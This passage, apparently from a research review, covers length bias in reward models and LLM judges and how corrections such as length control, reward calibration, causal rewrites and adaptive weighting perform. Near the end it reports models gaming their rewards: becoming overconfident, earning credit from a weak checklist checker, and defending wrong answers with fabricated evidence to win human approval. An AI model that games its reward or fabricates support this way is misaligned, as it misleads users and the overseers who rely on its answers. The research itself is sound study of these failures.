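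Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, compared the two versions. They measured how much the win rates of five models change when the models are told to write briefly, normally or at length. Length control reduced this variation from 27.9% to 11.0%. The rank correlation with an early 2024 ranking based on Chatbot Arena votes rose from 0.927 to 0.975.

Correcting for length improved agreement with human voters, even though they also like longer answers, probably because GPT-4 liked them more. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers GPT-4 preferred on AlpacaEval were 36% longer on average than those it rejected. In Arena votes the difference was 20%, although the two datasets contain different answers.

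Length control removes only part of the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long its answers were supposed to be. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality. Researchers still commonly use length-controlled win rates to compare corrections for length, including in work from 2026.

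Chatbot Arena's style control works in a similar way. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, chosen so that the difference between two models' strengths matches the log odds that voters prefer one to the other. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together, so each model's strength is adjusted for these differences.

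The formatting terms matter because long answers often have more formatting, and a regression with only a length term would attribute some of the appeal of lists to length. Zhang and colleagues found lists in 39% of the answers that Arena voters preferred and 32% of those they rejected. According to Lamparth and colleagues' review, length is a dominant style factor in the votes, and controlling for it substantially reorders the models.

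Neither regression can show why voters or judges preferred longer answers. If longer answers won because they included a warning the shorter ones left out, correcting for length would lower a model's score for being more helpful. Checking for this requires pairs of answers in which someone has changed the length, as in *JudgmentBench*.

Setting the length difference to zero also estimates the result of a comparison that nobody made. A model that cut its answers to the baseline's length would have to leave something out. The regression gives the missing words an average value, but the actual loss could range from nothing, if the model cut only padding, to a lot, if it cut its reasons.

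### Correcting the reward before training

A developer needs to correct the reward for length before training a model on it, whereas a benchmark can correct its scores afterwards. Huang and colleagues correct the reward without retraining the reward model. They assume that each score is the answer's real quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they take a large batch of scored answers and, for each length, fit a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. This line gives the typical score at that length, which they subtract from each answer's score.

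Suppose an answer of 1,200 characters scores 2.0 and one of 600 characters scores 1.6. If typical scores at those lengths are 1.5 and 0.9, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. They also tried a simpler correction that subtracts 0.001 points per character.

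| | Before tuning | Original reward | Charge per character | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, characters per answer | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, average of eight other benchmarks | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length-controlled win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
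| Gemma 2 9B, characters per answer | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, average of eight other benchmarks | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |

The simple length penalty produced most of the improvement. Neither correction fully reversed the drop in scores that tuning caused on the other benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics and general knowledge.

The method assumes that real quality doesn't depend on length. It also estimates the length bonus across all questions at once, whereas training compares answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by having five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers to a question. On AlpacaEval instructions, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same question, the average correlation, ignoring its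 direction, rose slightly from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, four of the five models favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five favored longer ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Differences between problems could explain the mathematics result. Suppose hard problems get long answers with low scores and easy problems get short answers with high scores. The typical score then falls with length, so the correction adds points to long answers, even if the reward model already gave the longest answer to each problem the highest score.

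The effect on quality was mostly small. On AlpacaEval, responses chosen by the corrected reward models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with those chosen by the uncorrected models. With one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A method from *One Bias After Another* removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the AlpacaEval results for four reward models and worsened them for the fifth. That paper shares three authors with the retest.

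Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the training pairs instead. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length but made the content worse, for example by replacing a fact.

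The first kind of rewrite shows which of a reward model's choices depend on length. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but usually reverses its choice when a rewrite removes the difference in length. Kim and colleagues counted such a pair as biased, and found that 47% of pairs were. They then trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer the original A to a version of the same length with worse content.

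The test used Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. That is no better than guessing, and a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would have scored 100%. The test therefore shows that the preference for length weakened, but not that the reward model learned to judge content. The retrained model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, was also close to chance, at 50.6%.

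Even so, a language model tuned with the retrained reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for one tuned with the original, and its answers were 45% shorter. The ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the length correction. Because the retrained reward model was so inaccurate, most of the benefit probably came from no longer rewarding padding. The result comes from one family of small models.

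Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train the reward model to account for the length the user asked for. They first showed that reward models may make little use of the question. Six reward models agreed with people on 56% to 64% of pairs of answers when they were given the real question, and on 58% to 65% when the words "empty prompt" replaced it. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched people's choices on about 60% of pairs.

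Ordinary preference data pair one question with two answers. Cai and colleagues also pair one answer with two versions of the question. A 150-word description of Jupiter fits "Describe Jupiter" better than it fits "Describe Jupiter in at most 50 words". Because the answer is the same, the reward model can't use length alone to pick the better match and has to compare the length with the request. Cai and colleagues report that this reduced length bias and improved compliance with length instructions across several models. Most questions don't specify a length, though, so the reward model still has to infer how much detail the user wants.

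### When the user wants a long answer

Zhao and colleagues, who developed a length correction, caution that people may really prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. A correction that removes all credit for length would then make the reward less accurate.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction depend on the question. Their reward model gives each answer two scores, one trained to be unrelated to length and the other trained to follow it. A third component reads only the question and decides how much length should count:

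reward = quality score + weight for this question × length score

A request to explain something to a five-year-old might get a high weight, and a question about what makes garlic taste spicy might get a low one. Bu and colleagues compared this weighting with two uniform corrections on WebGPT, the set of long answers that Singhal and colleagues also used. One balances the training pairs by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. The other learns separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score.

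| Reward model | Agreed with people | Wrong when people preferred the longer answer | Wrong when people preferred the shorter answer | Average tokens after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| Length score discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Weight depends on the question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

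The uniform corrections fixed many errors that favored long answers but introduced about as many that favored short ones. The adaptive method did better overall. GPT-4o preferred answers from the model tuned with this method 37% of the time and answers from the model tuned without correction 28% of the time, even though the uncorrected model's answers were longer. The balanced version lost the same comparison by 45% to 25%.

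The advantage in accuracy disappeared with two other base models, where the adaptive reward model agreed with people slightly less often than the uncorrected one (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%). The method also learns its weights from raters' choices, which don't show whether the raters were right to reward length. If raters overvalue filler in answers to legal questions, the reward model will learn that legal questions call for long answers.

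### Shorter answers that were more often wrong

Correcting a reward for one surface feature can shift optimization pressure to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. Rewards often depend on several features that vary together, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. A model that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may do so by sounding more confident.

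They demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They tuned it for 600 steps with GRPO and a larger reward model, capping answers at 256 tokens. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each reward and repeated each version with four random seeds. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of free-response factual questions, and asked for the probability that each answer was right.

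| | Before tuning | No charge | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

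Tuning without the length penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty seems to have caused the damage. The multiple-choice results would not have revealed the damage, and a test of how often the model dropped a correct answer when a user objected also showed no clear change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty removed hedging. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so hedges would be among the first things a model cut. But the model's stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while its accuracy fell by 15. It became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often, which the loss of hedges doesn't explain. The researchers also did not directly test whether the tuned model was exploiting the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher.

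Only the larger length penalty caused clear harm, and it made answers shorter than they had been before tuning. With the smaller penalty, answers were about as long as at the start, and the changes in accuracy and confidence could have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against penalizing length heavily than against removing a preference for it.

Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the remaining problem was that the models refused to answer too often. Zhang and colleagues examined a reward model before and after developers corrected it for several biases. After the correction, its preference for bold text fell, but it preferred an answer with a list to the same answer without one 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

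These results make it plausible that larger models also substitute one bias for another, but they don't show which bias will grow or by how much. Lamparth and colleagues used one small model, one reward model and one set of training questions. Their estimate of accuracy under the larger length penalty ranges from 29% to 52%. A larger model might be able to shorten its answers without losing accuracy, but it might also be better at finding whatever the reward model still overvalues.

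### What a fixed test set can't show

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, where they can check that its scores no longer correlate with length. But during tuning, the reward model scores answers that the language model writes, and the correlations between features may be different in those answers.

A simple case shows why this matters. Take the earlier example in which the reward gives 0.002 points per token, β is 0.1 and answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If lengths and other features follow a normal distribution, removing the reward for length changes another feature by

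−(0.002 ÷ 0.1) × covariance of that feature with length

compared with tuning on the uncorrected reward. Let stated confidence have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If confidence and length are unrelated in the model's own answers, the correction leaves confidence unchanged. If they correlate at −0.2, because the model hedges at length when it is unsure, the covariance is −200 and confidence rises by 4 points. If accuracy has the same spread and correlates with length at +0.2, accuracy falls by 4 points. A test set of other models' answers would give the same result in every case.

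Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models and hold the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed, so every test score is identical. After tuning, the first model improves with no change in other biases, the second improves but another bias changes, the third has a change in another bias without improving, and the fourth gets worse. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help predict which of these happens.

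The theorem shows that a fixed test set can fail to distinguish these outcomes, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Wen and colleagues tuned models against ten reward models and found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the reward models' accuracy on a standard test set and how well tuning turned out, so such test sets are informative but far from sufficient.

A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the answers of models tuned with and without the correction. They need to measure true quality and every other feature that might have changed. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* did part of this. It tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the tuned models' answers. The votes don't show whether a model won by being more accurate or more confident, and the voters may be biased themselves.

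Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training, including those by Huang, Kim, Cai and Bu and their colleagues. None of the papers reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of the five comes from the survey's own retest. Twelve others reported improvements but did not measure enough other features, and the remaining 13 left the effect on quality unclear. None measured the tuned model's confidence. These missing measurements don't show that the corrections failed.

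### Discounting, charging and checking

One way to correct a rating for length is to remove the credit an answer gets for being long. A stricter way is to lower the reward with each additional word. A third approach is to check the answer's claims and mark it down for false ones.

Suppose a model can add 50 words to an answer. The words could be a useful warning, a summary that repeats the answer, an honest statement of doubt, or an invented statistic. The reward model gives 0.1 points for the added length, plus 0.4 if the addition seems to have substance, as the warning and the statistic both do. A length penalty subtracts 0.2 points per 50 words. A checker catches half of all inventions and subtracts 2 points for each one it catches, so an invention loses 1 point on average.

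| Correction | Useful warning | Repeated summary | Honest doubt | Invented statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Discount length | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Charge for length | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Check claims | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Discount length and check claims | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Discounting length takes away the reason to pad, but the invented statistic still raises the rating as much as the true warning. Discounting also can't recover information that length no longer carries. In the earlier example based on *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, even a reader who discounted the signal correctly made larger errors than before AI.

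It can still prevent further loss. As in the example based on *Muddled Information*, a smaller reward per token keeps a model's final length closer to its natural length. A reader could then learn more about the model from the length of its responses, provided that its natural length was related to quality and nobody started rewarding length again.

A per-word penalty discourages padding, but in this example it also removes the honest statement of doubt, because the reward model scores neither as substance. The penalty is the same for good and bad answers, so it doesn't satisfy the single-crossing condition. Only the reward model's ability to recognize substance can separate them, and it mistakes the invented statistic for substance.

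Checking an answer's claims is the only correction that penalizes worse answers more, so it can again separate good answers from bad ones even when adding words takes no effort, as in Lachmann and colleagues' account of honest signals. Checking doesn't catch padding, because a repeated sentence can be true, so it works best alongside a discount for length.

The reliability of checking also depends on the checker. Lamparth and colleagues describe experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a model trained against a checklist that put about 90% of its weight on things an answer should contain. Meeting those criteria was associated with longer answers, while meeting the criteria about what to leave out was not. When a weak model did the checking, the share of newly credited items that stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Judges who didn't use the checklist rated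 the trained model higher than the original for completeness but lower for factual correctness and conciseness.

Human checkers can fail in a similar way. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, models trained on human ratings learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selective evidence. People with limited time approved the answers more often, although the answers were barely more correct.
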